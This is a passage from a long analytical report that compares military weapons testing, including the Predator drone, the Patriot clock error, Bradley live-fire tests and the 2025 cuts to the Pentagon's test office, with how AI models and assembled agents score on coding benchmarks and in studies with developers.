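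The Predator had more trouble in the seven-day phase. The local commander had banned flights with its de-icing wings after the program office discovered an unsafe flight profile, so the aircraft couldn't fly through cloud. Bad weather grounded it three times, the unit lost use of the range for another 24 hours, and flying time fell to nearly half of what the testers had planned. The testers also didn't ask the strike crews and planners who would use the Predator's pictures for their opinion of them. DOT&E still considered the test adequate.

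DOT&E estimated that the Predator could be on station 60 percent of the time at the required distance. Its errors in locating targets were about twice the allowed size. Its radio was unreliable, and even rain restricted its missions. It needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average, but continuous coverage required flights of at least 20 hours.

The Air Force's own testers judged the Predator less harshly on the basis of the same test. They rated it effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite its persistent reliability problems. DOT&E says the two organizations agreed about the limitations but disagreed about how much they would hurt the missions in the requirements document. In the minehunting program, by contrast, the Navy and DOT&E had counted different failures.

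### What changed in Afghanistan

The unarmed Predator had some success before the test. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) reports that in September 2000 the drone twice filmed a man in Afghanistan who appeared to be Osama bin Laden. At the second sighting, no submarine was in position to launch a cruise missile at him.

A project to arm the drone was already under way. In June 2000 General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, chose the Hellfire, a 100-pound antitank missile that Army helicopters carried. He gave the job to Big Safari, an Air Force office that modifies equipment quickly and skips most of the usual acquisition steps. Its engineers had to find out whether the missile's exhaust would damage the aircraft or throw it into a spin. Helicopters launched the missile from below 2,000 feet, so the engineers also had to rewrite its software to let a Predator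 fire it from about 15,000 feet.

The team first fired an inert Hellfire in January 2001, from a Predator chained to a concrete pad. It fired a live one in flight that February and worked up to shots from 15,000 feet in May. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002), 12 of 16 Hellfires scored direct hits on old tanks. But Whittle writes that in shots at a mock-up of bin Laden's house, the missile punched through the wall and burrowed into the ground because its charge was made to pierce armor, so it was unlikely to seriously wound anyone who wasn't very close.

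Meanwhile, a consultant found a way to control the Predator drone from the United States through a satellite, a ground antenna in Europe and a fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic. On October 7, 2001, a crew in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader Mullah Omar to a compound and fired a Hellfire missile, which destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, probably bodyguards. The strike showed a new capability but did not kill Omar, and Air & Space Forces Magazine warned in 2002 that claims of success for the armed Predator might be overstated.

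The Predator's video may have mattered more than its missiles. During the Kosovo war, controllers who saw a Serbian tank on the Predator's screen had to describe its surroundings to pilots by voice. In the October 2000 test, someone had to carry the radar images from the ground station on floppy disks. In November 2001, engineers took a few days to fit an AC-130 gunship, a heavily armed ground-attack aircraft, with an antenna, a receiver and two video screens from a local store. Gunship crews could then study a target before its defenders heard the engines. An officer at the headquarters running the war told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a gunship working with a Predator usually hit its target after one practice round.

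Ground troops soon received a portable version. Whittle describes a raid in which a soldier used it to warn his unit of two possible ambushes, and then to stop the unit from firing on people who turned out to be women and children.

### Whether the test was wrong

Many of the faults the testers had found reappeared in the war. At least three Predators crashed in the first months, two because ice formed on their wings. The cameras gave poor pictures from above the weather, so crews flew lower and into the clouds. The satellite link sometimes broke and was hard to restore. AccessWDUN, a local news site, reported in 2002 that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed within six months.

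There is also a case against the test. The 60 percent estimate came from a shortened trial and assumed that crews would relieve one aircraft with another using a procedure the Air Force had developed only for the test. The Air Force testers' milder verdict also fits the drone's later use better. But the Predator faced no enemy in the test, and its crews worked over ranges where they trained routinely, so it's not clear that the conditions were unfair to it overall.

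A change of mission explains more of the gap between the Predator's test results and its performance in Afghanistan. The Predator was required to provide continuous coverage far from base, and the Air Force wanted it to locate targets accurately in less than ideal weather. But commanders in Afghanistan often wanted to watch a single convoy or house. DOT&E had written that a Predator could carry out surveillance, reconnaissance and damage assessment if weather, threats and other sources of uncertainty did not interfere, which roughly describes its successes there.

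The Predator did worse where an enemy could contest the air. In late 2002 Iraqi fighters were chasing Predators over Iraq, so Big Safari armed some of them with Stinger antiaircraft missiles. On December 23 a MiG-25 fighter and a Predator fired at each other, and only the MiG's missile hit. Yet Whittle reports that no Iraqi fighter attacked a Predator again through the American invasion the following March. Jumper said the missiles were meant to scare the Iraqi pilots, since the chance of hitting a fighter was tiny. A test that counted hits would have given the Stinger a very low score without measuring whether it scared pilots away.

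DOT&E attributed the gap between test and field results largely to commanders who kept the Predator within its known limits and operators who had found "somewhat effective but often cumbersome" ways around its deficiencies. The gunship link is a good example of such a workaround. A crew watching the Predator's live video could look for the target with the gunship's own sensors, so an error in the Predator's coordinates probably mattered less.

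The test was mostly right about the aircraft, but its conclusion was a poor guide to how useful the aircraft would be in a different job with new partners. "Better in the field" is also a loose claim, because no known measurements of time on station or target-location error in Afghanistan can be compared with those from Nevada. Much of the praise came from Air Force officers, and the institute that published Whittle's history belongs to an association that promotes air power.

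The Predator's October 2000 test didn't cover the strike role. DOT&E later confirmed that the tested system was the basic reconnaissance version. In 2009, DOT&E evaluated the Predator's larger armed successor, the MQ-9, and rated it effective at destroying targets and suitable for service. The office couldn't judge how well the MQ-9 found targets, because the radar wasn't ready.

### Joint STARS, from the Gulf War to Bosnia

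The E-8 Joint STARS, a converted Boeing 707 airliner with a radar for tracking vehicles on the ground, was used in combat even earlier in its development. Two developmental aircraft flew in the 1991 Gulf War. A program description posted by the Federation of American Scientists calls their performance outstanding and says it demonstrated the system's operational utility.

Its operational test was supposed to begin in November 1995. GAO's *Tactical Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon delayed and then changed the test because it needed the aircraft in Bosnia, where NATO was enforcing a peace agreement. The evidence for the production decision came instead from a combined developmental and operational test in the summer of 1995 and an evaluation during the Bosnian deployment from January to March 1996.

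DOT&E accepted that Joint STARS had been useful in both operations but warned, in a passage that FlightGlobal quoted in 1996, that many required capabilities "have not yet been demonstrated". It listed problems with communications, software and the airframe, and with terrain and clutter that hid vehicles from the radar. The aircraft had not shown that it could fly at its required maximum altitude. The Pentagon approved production of 19 aircraft on September 17, 1996. Three days later, in *Joint STARS Production Decision*, GAO objected that the system was not mature enough and that its testing might not have been realistic or unbiased.

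These verdicts are compatible because the Air Force said that two aircraft had helped commanders in one war, while DOT&E asked whether the system could meet all its requirements. Moving vehicles are also easier for radar to detect in open desert than in Bosnia's hills, where they have more places to hide. Years later, DOT&E summarized the 1996 result as effective "in operations other than war", limiting the finding to the kind of mission the evaluators had seen.

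Joint STARS is weaker evidence than the Predator of a weapon outdoing its test, because the praise came before the test and no score from the Gulf can be compared with one from Bosnia. When a deployment serves as the test, the crews, terrain and customers are real, but the evaluators see only the tasks the operation happens to require. If nobody has to track an armored division under fire, they learn very little about whether the aircraft could do it.

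### The Patriot's disputed success

In early reports from the Gulf War, the Patriot, an Army air-defense missile, seemed a much greater surprise. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), it was designed to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. The Army later adapted it for use against short-range ballistic missiles, but before the war had never used it against Iraq's Scuds, which flew at about five times the speed of sound. In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged.

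Early claims for the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War implied that it had intercepted about 98 percent of the Scuds it engaged. The Army later reduced its claims to about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel. A 1992 GAO review of the Army's evidence found strong support for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who studied television footage of the engagements, argued that the true rate could be close to zero.

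GAO's 9 percent is the share of engagements with good evidence of success, so the real success rate could have been higher. Nobody collected the data needed to settle the question. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to attach external ones for fear that they might shut the system down. If the Army had stopped at its first count, the Patriot would now look like the most impressive case of a weapon outperforming its design. Reports of unexpectedly good performance therefore need the same checking as reports of failure, though few people want to do that checking in wartime.

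### The clock error at Dhahran

The Israelis attached recorders to their Patriots, and on February 11, 1991, the Army learned of a fault from the data. After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second since the system last started.

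The Patriot's computer converted that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second with each tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and the error had grown to 0.3433 seconds. GAO's figures imply a target speed of about 2,000 meters per second, at which a missile travels 687 meters in that time.

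| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent of the range gate after eight hours. Because the shift grew in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, and the target would then fall outside the gate. The Army never made that calculation, and its officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software by February 16, and on February 21 they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

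On February 25 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO says the corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on February 24, so it may have been in the country but not yet installed on the battery when the Scud hit.

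The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. A test that followed this mission profile would have produced a shift of a few meters to a few dozen meters, and the system would probably have passed. Both the Predator and the Patriot met conditions in the field that their planners hadn't expected, but in the Patriot's case those conditions made a small flaw deadly.

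### Testing for a minimum and testing for a maximum

A weapons test asks whether a system does at least what the military requires. Suppose *P*(*c*) is the performance of a system in configuration *c*, *c₀* is the configuration that the troops will receive, and *L* is the required level. The testers want to show that

*P*(*c₀*) ≥ *L*

An inability argument needs a ceiling. If *U* is the level at which an AI agent's ability becomes dangerous, the developer has to show that

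*P*(*c*) < *U* for every configuration *c* that someone could realistically assemble

This is a much larger claim. A good test of *c₀* can establish the minimum, but it doesn't directly measure what the same model can do with another tool, a better operator or more time. A success proves that a system can do something, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it in that configuration, with those operators and that number of attempts. By the any-success formula, extra attempts alone can turn a low score into near-certain success.

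The Predator's October 2000 test shows how quickly a correct low score can go out of date. Had the testers asked whether the drone could destroy a truck by itself, the answer would have been no, but four months later a Predator hit a target with a live missile. Most of what it needed already existed at the time of the test. The Army had thousands of Hellfires, the Navy was using them with a laser-aiming turret on its helicopters, and Big Safari had flown the same turret on Predators during the Kosovo war. To estimate the most the drone could do, a tester would have had to consider equipment that other services already had.

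Some claims about what a weapon cannot do are easier to defend because they hold for every plausible configuration. No new missile or video link would have let an aircraft with a top speed of 120 knots outrun a jet. But engineers can sometimes raise a physical limit that looks fixed. The attachment points in the Predator's wings could carry 100 pounds each, too little for a Hellfire missile and its launch rail, so the manufacturer strengthened them.

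Military testers have little reason to find out the most a weapon can do. Someone has to explain a failure and pay for the repair, but the inquiry usually ends once a weapon passes, even if it exceeded the requirement. After Kosovo, Air Combat Command even removed the laser turrets from its Predators because no official requirement called for them. Thomas Christie, who became the Pentagon's test director in 2001, wanted his office to report what each weapon had demonstrated so far, as well as whether it had passed. Such reports would record good results, but only for the things testers had tried.

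The consequences of underestimating a system also differ. A useful drone program may be delayed or cancelled, whereas an AI developer may believe a dangerous agent is harmless and release it with too few safeguards.

No one knows how often weapons outperform their tests. Official tallies, such as DOT&E's, count shortfalls, and the Army equipment that did better in operational than in developmental testing shows only a difference between two tests. The evidence here from actual use is limited to the Predator, the less clear case of Joint STARS, and doubtful early claims about the Patriot. All three systems are famous because a war began while they were available. These cases show how a system can exceed its test but not how often that happens, and AI agents that outscore their underlying models need their own measurements.

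## Whether independent testers change the outcome

In 1985 the US Army fired ten antitank munitions at Bradley fighting vehicles loaded with fuel and live ammunition. It aimed all ten to miss the ammunition, because its testers thought they already knew what a hit there would do. James Burton, an Air Force colonel who oversaw such tests for the Secretary of Defense's staff, wanted the shots to land where an enemy's would. The dispute ended with a heavier, redesigned Bradley and a new testing law, so it is a good test of whether independent testers change weapons or only report on them.

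### The Bradley dispute

The Bradley carries infantry into battle alongside tanks, with up to nine soldiers in the infantry version. The Bradley's armor could stop rounds of up to 14.5 millimeters, about the size a heavy machine gun fires. But Gebicke (1987), in *Army Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*, told Congress for GAO that the vehicle also held highly explosive 25-millimeter shells and antitank missiles. A weapon that pierced the armor and hit this ammunition could destroy the vehicle and its crew.

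In 1983 the Pentagon proposed a joint program to fire real weapons at complete vehicles, aircraft and ships. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), only the Air Force agreed at first, with conditions. The Marine Corps recommended against the program, while the Army, the Navy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted further study. Their objections included duplication of existing work and high costs for an uncertain return. The Joint Chiefs added that simulation had generally worked well.

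Simulation here meant the computer models that the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory used to estimate the chance that a hit would knock out a vehicle. The experimental data behind them came mainly from a series of Canadian trials from 1959. The laboratory wanted live shots mainly to check the models. An inert vehicle, with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition, is often better for that purpose, because testers can trace the fragments afterwards and shoot at the vehicle again. A "full-up" vehicle, carrying fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid, may burn out after one shot.

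A small trial in the joint program compared shots at loaded and inert tanks. Testers fired three times at an old tank hulk packed with fuel and ammunition, and each shot caused an explosion or an uncontrolled fire. Shots at an inert M-48 tank gave detailed information about the damage behind the armor. The Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that each method had its uses. GAO thought the comparison was unfair because the hulk was a different model, had already burned once, and had lost most of its insides.

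Burton saw the program's main purpose as finding out what injured crews, so that engineers could change the design. GAO found that the models represented the main causes of casualties poorly, if at all. An inert vehicle can't explode, so testing one leaves out the interaction between the incoming weapon and the cargo, much as component tests leave out the interfaces between components. The Army's testers replied, reasonably, that nobody doubted what a hit on the ammunition would do, and that a shot there would use up a scarce vehicle to confirm it. But people can know that such a hit is disastrous without knowing how often it would happen in combat, or how many soldiers would live if the ammunition were stored somewhere else.

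GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) concluded that the first tests had not realistically shown the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and that the test conditions had made it look less vulnerable than it was. The Army had tested only the cavalry version, which carries five people. Burton himself concluded that most antitank weapons did considerable damage and that the stored ammunition was a major hazard to the crew. He also worried about the vehicle's halon gas and the effects of a weapon vaporizing the aluminum armor.

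The Army also fired ten comparison shots at a foreign infantry vehicle, to show that powerful weapons would destroy it too. The Army loaded the vehicle with American munitions, which generally had heavier explosive charges than the munitions it would really carry. A draft of the test report noted that this could make the vehicle react more violently, though officials argued that it could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots. The report to Congress omitted the problem and cited the comparison as evidence that the Bradley was less vulnerable.

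GAO was concerned that anyone who chooses shots by judgment can be biased without noticing it, and it saw some form of random selection as the only way to avoid the accusation. Earlier investigators had not concluded that the Army biased its choice of shots on purpose.

### What changed in the Bradley

The dispute had reached Congress by January 1986. An Army account of a House hearing that month, posted as *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), lists Burton and General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's second most senior officer, among the witnesses. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (November 1986) reports that the Army began a second phase of tests in March and then suspended it because it disagreed with the Pentagon. Congress then ordered live-fire and operational tests of improved Bradleys.

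A National Research Council board devised a way to choose impact points at random, weighted by where weapons hit vehicles in combat, and the Army adopted it. All but one of the tests in the Army's new plan involved fire or explosion. The plan also made assessing casualties an explicit objective, which GAO had not seen in any other live-fire plan.

These tests were more realistic but still small. The plan was to compare standard and improved Bradleys in 12 matched pairs of shots. The results would be analyzed with a sign test, which records only which vehicle did better in each pair. The improved vehicle would have to do better in at least ten of the 12 pairs to show a difference at the usual 5 percent level. If it had a 75 percent chance of doing better in each pair, it would reach ten only 39 percent of the time. GAO criticized the plan because such a test would detect only very large differences.

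The Army tested two sets of changes to the Bradley. One vehicle had extra steel armor, reactive armor that explodes outward when hit, an interior liner to catch fragments, and ammunition stored in safer places within the hull. The other carried its fuel and missiles on the outside and kept its shells in separate compartments. Gebicke reported that the Army chose a package close to the first. It planned to build about 3,200 more Bradleys with these changes and to modify many of its existing ones. Army officials put the added cost over the vehicles' lifetime at $1.6 billion, or about $235,000 for each of the 6,800 Bradleys in the planned force.

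The Army then repeated a familiar mistake by selecting steel armor heavier than the armor it had tested. The vehicle now weighed 65,000 pounds, up from about 60,000 in the tests and 50,000 in the original design. The 60,000-pound version could swim but had trouble climbing out of the water on steep or slippery banks. By December 1987, nobody had run a swimming test at 65,000 pounds.

Congress put the live-fire law into the same act that ordered the new Bradley tests. The law required tests early enough for engineers to correct a design before full-rate production, and it mainly emphasized casualties. Compliance was slow. The National Academies found that the services believed they could satisfy the law without testing complete, fully loaded vehicles. The services asked for no waivers, partly because they expected a waiver to carry a stigma.

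The Bradley's history is good evidence that outsiders changed the tests, but weaker evidence that they caused every change in the vehicle, since the Army already had a program to make the Bradley more survivable by December 1985. The credit does not belong mainly to DOT&E either. Terrill dates that office's responsibility for live-fire testing to 1986, but in 1987 GAO still described such tests as the responsibility of the Pentagon's research and engineering staff, where Burton had worked. Burton had enough authority to reject the Army's plans, and Congress was willing to listen when the Army resisted.

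### The case against a separate test office

The services complained in 1983 that outside testing duplicates work, and the complaint has persisted. DOT&E analyzes much of the same data as the services' own test agencies. Sometimes the second analysis matters a great deal, as it did in the minehunting program, but it is not always the better one. The Air Force's testers judged the Predator less harshly than DOT&E did, and experience in the war in Afghanistan arguably supported their verdict more than DOT&E's.

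Testing is fairly cheap. GAO found in 1987 that live-fire tests, which destroy expensive equipment, account for a very small percentage of a program's total cost. Fixing the faults that tests reveal costs more; for the Bradley, it cost $1.6 billion. A program manager may feel that the testers imposed this cost, even though the faults existed before the tests.

Complaints about delay also combine the time a test takes with the time needed to fix the problems it finds. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments have found no undue delay or expense from the testing, but it doesn't name those assessments. Most of the serious problems in DOT&E's fiscal 2014 count were known before the operational test began. Any delay to fix those problems would have been needed even without DOT&E, unless the Pentagon was willing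 to give troops weapons with known faults.

Some delays do come from oversight. The armored-vehicle part of the joint live-fire program started almost two years late, and GAO attributed this largely to a long argument between the testers and the Secretary of Defense's staff. The aircraft part had no such argument and slipped less, although both parts were short of targets. Delay can also get people killed in a war. Skipping most of the usual acquisition steps helped the Air Force arm the Predator in months.

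The strongest objection is that independent tests often come too late to be useful. The Army had already built roughly half of its planned Bradleys when it settled on a safer version. By the time of an initial operational test, the design is nearly final, the factory is running, and members of Congress have jobs in their districts to protect. The usual reply is to involve testers sooner. In 1987, GAO recommended that the Pentagon first fire at fully loaded subsystems as engineers developed them, and then at the whole vehicle. A defense official similarly told CNN (2025) that early data makes problems "much cheaper and faster" to find.

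The Pentagon has been slow to involve testers early. In a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross quoted a December 2025 report on test policy, in which GAO found that the rules for the two kinds of program that account for most weapons spending largely failed to reflect leading practices such as early tester involvement. By August 12, 2026, according to the letter, the Pentagon and the services had carried out none of the report's 13 recommendations. Early involvement also has drawbacks. A tester who helps with a design may later go easy on it, and attending years of developmental tests takes more staff than judging one field test at the end.

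An independent office doesn't guarantee good tests either. Five years after Congress created DOT&E, GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) reviewed the operational tests of six systems and found them inadequate. The Pentagon had often changed test plans after initial approval, in ways that made the tests less realistic and favored the weapon. The troops knew the test range too well for the stress to be convincing, and contractors and consultants did some of the on-site monitoring. The services' own agencies run such tests, and DOT&E only oversees them.

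### The cuts of 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sharply reduced the office in a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put its other civilian staff on leave pending dismissal, and ended its contractor support within a week. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

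Hegseth estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year but gave no breakdown. The office lost at most about a hundred civilian posts, so little of that can come from salaries, and most must come from contracts and other spending. Warren and Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80 percent. If they mean the same cut, the office had cost a little under $400 million a year. The $300 million is 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon has since proposed for 2027.

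The Army had spent about $1.8 billion on the failed Sergeant York gun when the Pentagon cancelled it, as much as six years of Hegseth's savings even before adjusting for inflation. But this comparison supports independent testing only if the testers cause such cancellations or bring them forward, and nobody knows how often they do.

Counts of the office's staff and programs differ, mainly because they cover different things. The older program counts below come from the *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing* that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office sent in October 2025, and from POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

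| Source | What they counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Authorized civilian positions | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, August 2026 | Authorized civilian positions, citing GAO's briefing slides | 126 | 30 |
| GAO | Programs on the oversight list, by fiscal year | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
| Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, October 2025 | Programs on the list before and after a revision that summer | 251 | 157 |
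| POGO | Programs whose operational testing the office oversees | 251 | 152 |

Warren and Norcross don't explain who is counted in the figure of 126 but not in GAO's 89. The larger figure may include civilians on the services' payrolls, whom Hegseth ordered back to their services. The letter and many news reports mention a 74 percent staff reduction, but the two pairs of numbers give reductions of 76 and 66 percent. By GAO's count, the office had recovered about a quarter of its lost posts by January 2026.

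The cuts were uneven. The group that covers land warfare fell from 19 authorized civilians to four, then rose to five, while the group for space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to three and recovered to nine. Because the list of programs also shrank, the number of programs per authorized civilian rose only from about three before the cuts to just under four in January 2026. That ratio excludes the contractors, who had done much of the analysis.

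In June 2026 GAO reported that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff said they had more programs to cover, or programs in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the damage is easier to check. Ending the support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the data. The office also lost secure rooms it needed for classified programs.

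The memo allowed the office at most one member of the government's senior executive service. GAO found, in briefing passages that Warren and Norcross quote, that the eliminated deputy director positions had given the office a more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programs. Burton's case suggests that such standing matters, since a junior analyst would have struggled to reject an Army test plan.

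### Programs that avoid the test

Many programs now use the middle tier of acquisition, the Pentagon's route for rapid prototyping and fielding. Congress appropriated $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 so that DOT&E could oversee more of them. The office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 as of February 2026, according to figures from GAO's briefing that Warren and Norcross quote. DOT&E staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, though GAO gave no count of programs that had done so. The alternative pathway that Congress ordered in December 2025 will let more programs legally skip an initial operational test.

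The office also dropped operational-test oversight of some large programs, including the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, according to Warren's October letter. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found that the office's new oversight list kept the XM7, the Army's new standard rifle, and its ammunition under live-fire oversight only. The services' agencies will still run their own trials, so the rifle will still be tested in the field, but without DOT&E's oversight. The live-fire tests that DOT&E still oversees mainly measure what a weapon does to its target. The M16's troubles came from powder, dirt and poor cleaning, and such problems are more likely to show up when ordinary soldiers use a rifle for weeks.

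Hegseth's reasons for making the cuts when he did are in dispute. The October letter cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. A defense official told CNN that the office had not intended to slow the project and wanted to make sure it worked against realistic threats.

### The missing annual reports

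On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO. A Pentagon official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a site for authorized personnel. The Pentagon said it did this because adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

The worry has some basis, because facts about a weapon that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined. But removing links was a poor remedy. The files were still online more than two weeks later, and anyone who wanted to feed them to an AI could have saved copies years earlier. Withholding future reports would protect more, but the official didn't say whether the Pentagon would do that.

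The office had restricted its findings before. It took the reports down for a time after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* notes that journalists could still get paper copies. In 2021 its director defended producing a fuller, restricted version of the annual report for Congress alongside a public one. He said he wanted to keep details from adversaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021).

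POGO argues that the latest removal appears illegal. Besides section 139, it cites section 122a of Title 10, which requires the Pentagon to make such reports public. Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth asking him to restore the reports and to answer 26 questions by August 26, including who had calculated the $300 million and how the office chose which programs to drop. Terrill mentions no answer in the August 31 story. The administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, Responsible Statecraft reports, although the law now requires the Pentagon to request enough money for it.

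### Why a fair comparison is hard

The evidence so far shows that DOT&E can oversee less than it could in early 2025, but it doesn't yet show that weapons have become worse. Weapons take years to develop, and most of those in the field today were tested before the cuts. The poor ratings from fiscal 2025 don't show that the cuts made weapons worse either, because that year was two-thirds over when Hegseth signed the memo.

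Future ratings may not help much. If GAO's sources are right, the harm will be faults that nobody records. The official failure rate could then fall while the weapons stayed the same or got worse. It could also rise if the office kept only the most troubled programs on its list.

Comparing weapons from before and after 1983 doesn't isolate DOT&E's effect either. Weapons met their reliability requirements less often in the late 1990s than in the late 1980s, and the office existed throughout. The Pentagon also lost acquisition staff and dropped standards in that period, so few people would conclude that the office made weapons less reliable, and an improvement would have been just as hard to credit to it.

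Programs with and without DOT&E oversight also differ from the start. DOT&E oversees the largest and most complicated programs, which would fail more often under any testers. Comparisons of AI systems with and without outside evaluation will have the same problem. Programs without oversight also usually lack an independent score, so the comparison would be between DOT&E's count of failures and a service's own. DOT&E may also influence a program before testing it. A manager who expects a hard test may fix a faulty radar a year early, and the program will then look as if it never needed an independent tester.

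An experiment could avoid most of this. Congress could assign oversight at random among middle-tier programs of similar size, then have one organization count failures in all of them after two years of service. No one appears to have proposed it. The services would probably object to leaving a dangerous weapon's oversight to chance, but the current oversight list already leaves out about 95 middle-tier programs.

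The programs that left the oversight list in 2025 offer a rougher substitute. Excluding those that had finished testing or been cancelled leaves perhaps a few dozen. If 50 percent of overseen weapons fell short in service and 65 percent of the others did, the effect would be large, but a comparison of 40 programs of each kind would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

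## Measured gaps between AI models tested alone and assembled agents

Unlike weapons testers, AI researchers can copy a model exactly, give each copy different tools or teammates, and repeat a task hundreds of times for less than the price of one missile. In principle, they can therefore separate the effect of assembling a system from the effects of a new task or a stricter judge.

An agent's score depends on at least four things:

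score = *P*(*m*, *s*, *t*, *g*)

Here *m* is the model, *s* is everything around it (scaffold, teammates and users), *t* is the task and *g* is the grading rule. To isolate the effect of assembly, researchers have to change only *s*. Several of the best-known studies also change *t* or *g*.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Many coding benchmarks grade an agent's work automatically. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and an agent solves one if its code passes a set of tests. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the people who maintain such projects would accept the code.

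Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025, along with 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect score. On that scale, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The unadjusted gap was 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from strict or inconsistent reviewing.

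The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so chance could move the 68 percent by about 13 points either way. But a rough calculation from METR's counts gives a gap of 18 to 30 points for any value in that range, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises after a review. METR thinks better prompting could prevent many rejections, and it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

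Both graders judged the same code, with no added tool, user or second agent, so the 24-point gap reflects a difference in scoring. The closest weapons case is the Navy's minehunting vehicle, whose estimated reliability differed sixfold depending on who counted the hours and failures.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work on only one problem.

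*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on maintainers' standards, built by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of those faults scores zero. One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. A user would see the same message, but the code failed because a later edit to the function would affect only part of the warning.

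Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October. Its reference solutions change 67 percent more files than those in version 1.1, and its grading criteria are more demanding. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on both versions, but its score fell from 54.6 to 45.5 percent. Kimi K3's fell from 44.2 to 17.7 percent. The eight models Cognition compared scored within 11 points of each other on the old version, but their scores spread over 28 points on the new one. SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth.

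Similar scores on the smaller tasks thus poorly predicted how the models would compare on larger ones. Cognition changed the tasks and the grading together, so it is unclear from the scores how much each change contributed. The scores reflect the scaffold that ran each model as well as the model itself. A page on the earlier version by the research group Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*, lists several scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin.

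### Developers working with AI

METR has also tested AI with real users. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

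AI made the developers' tasks take 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

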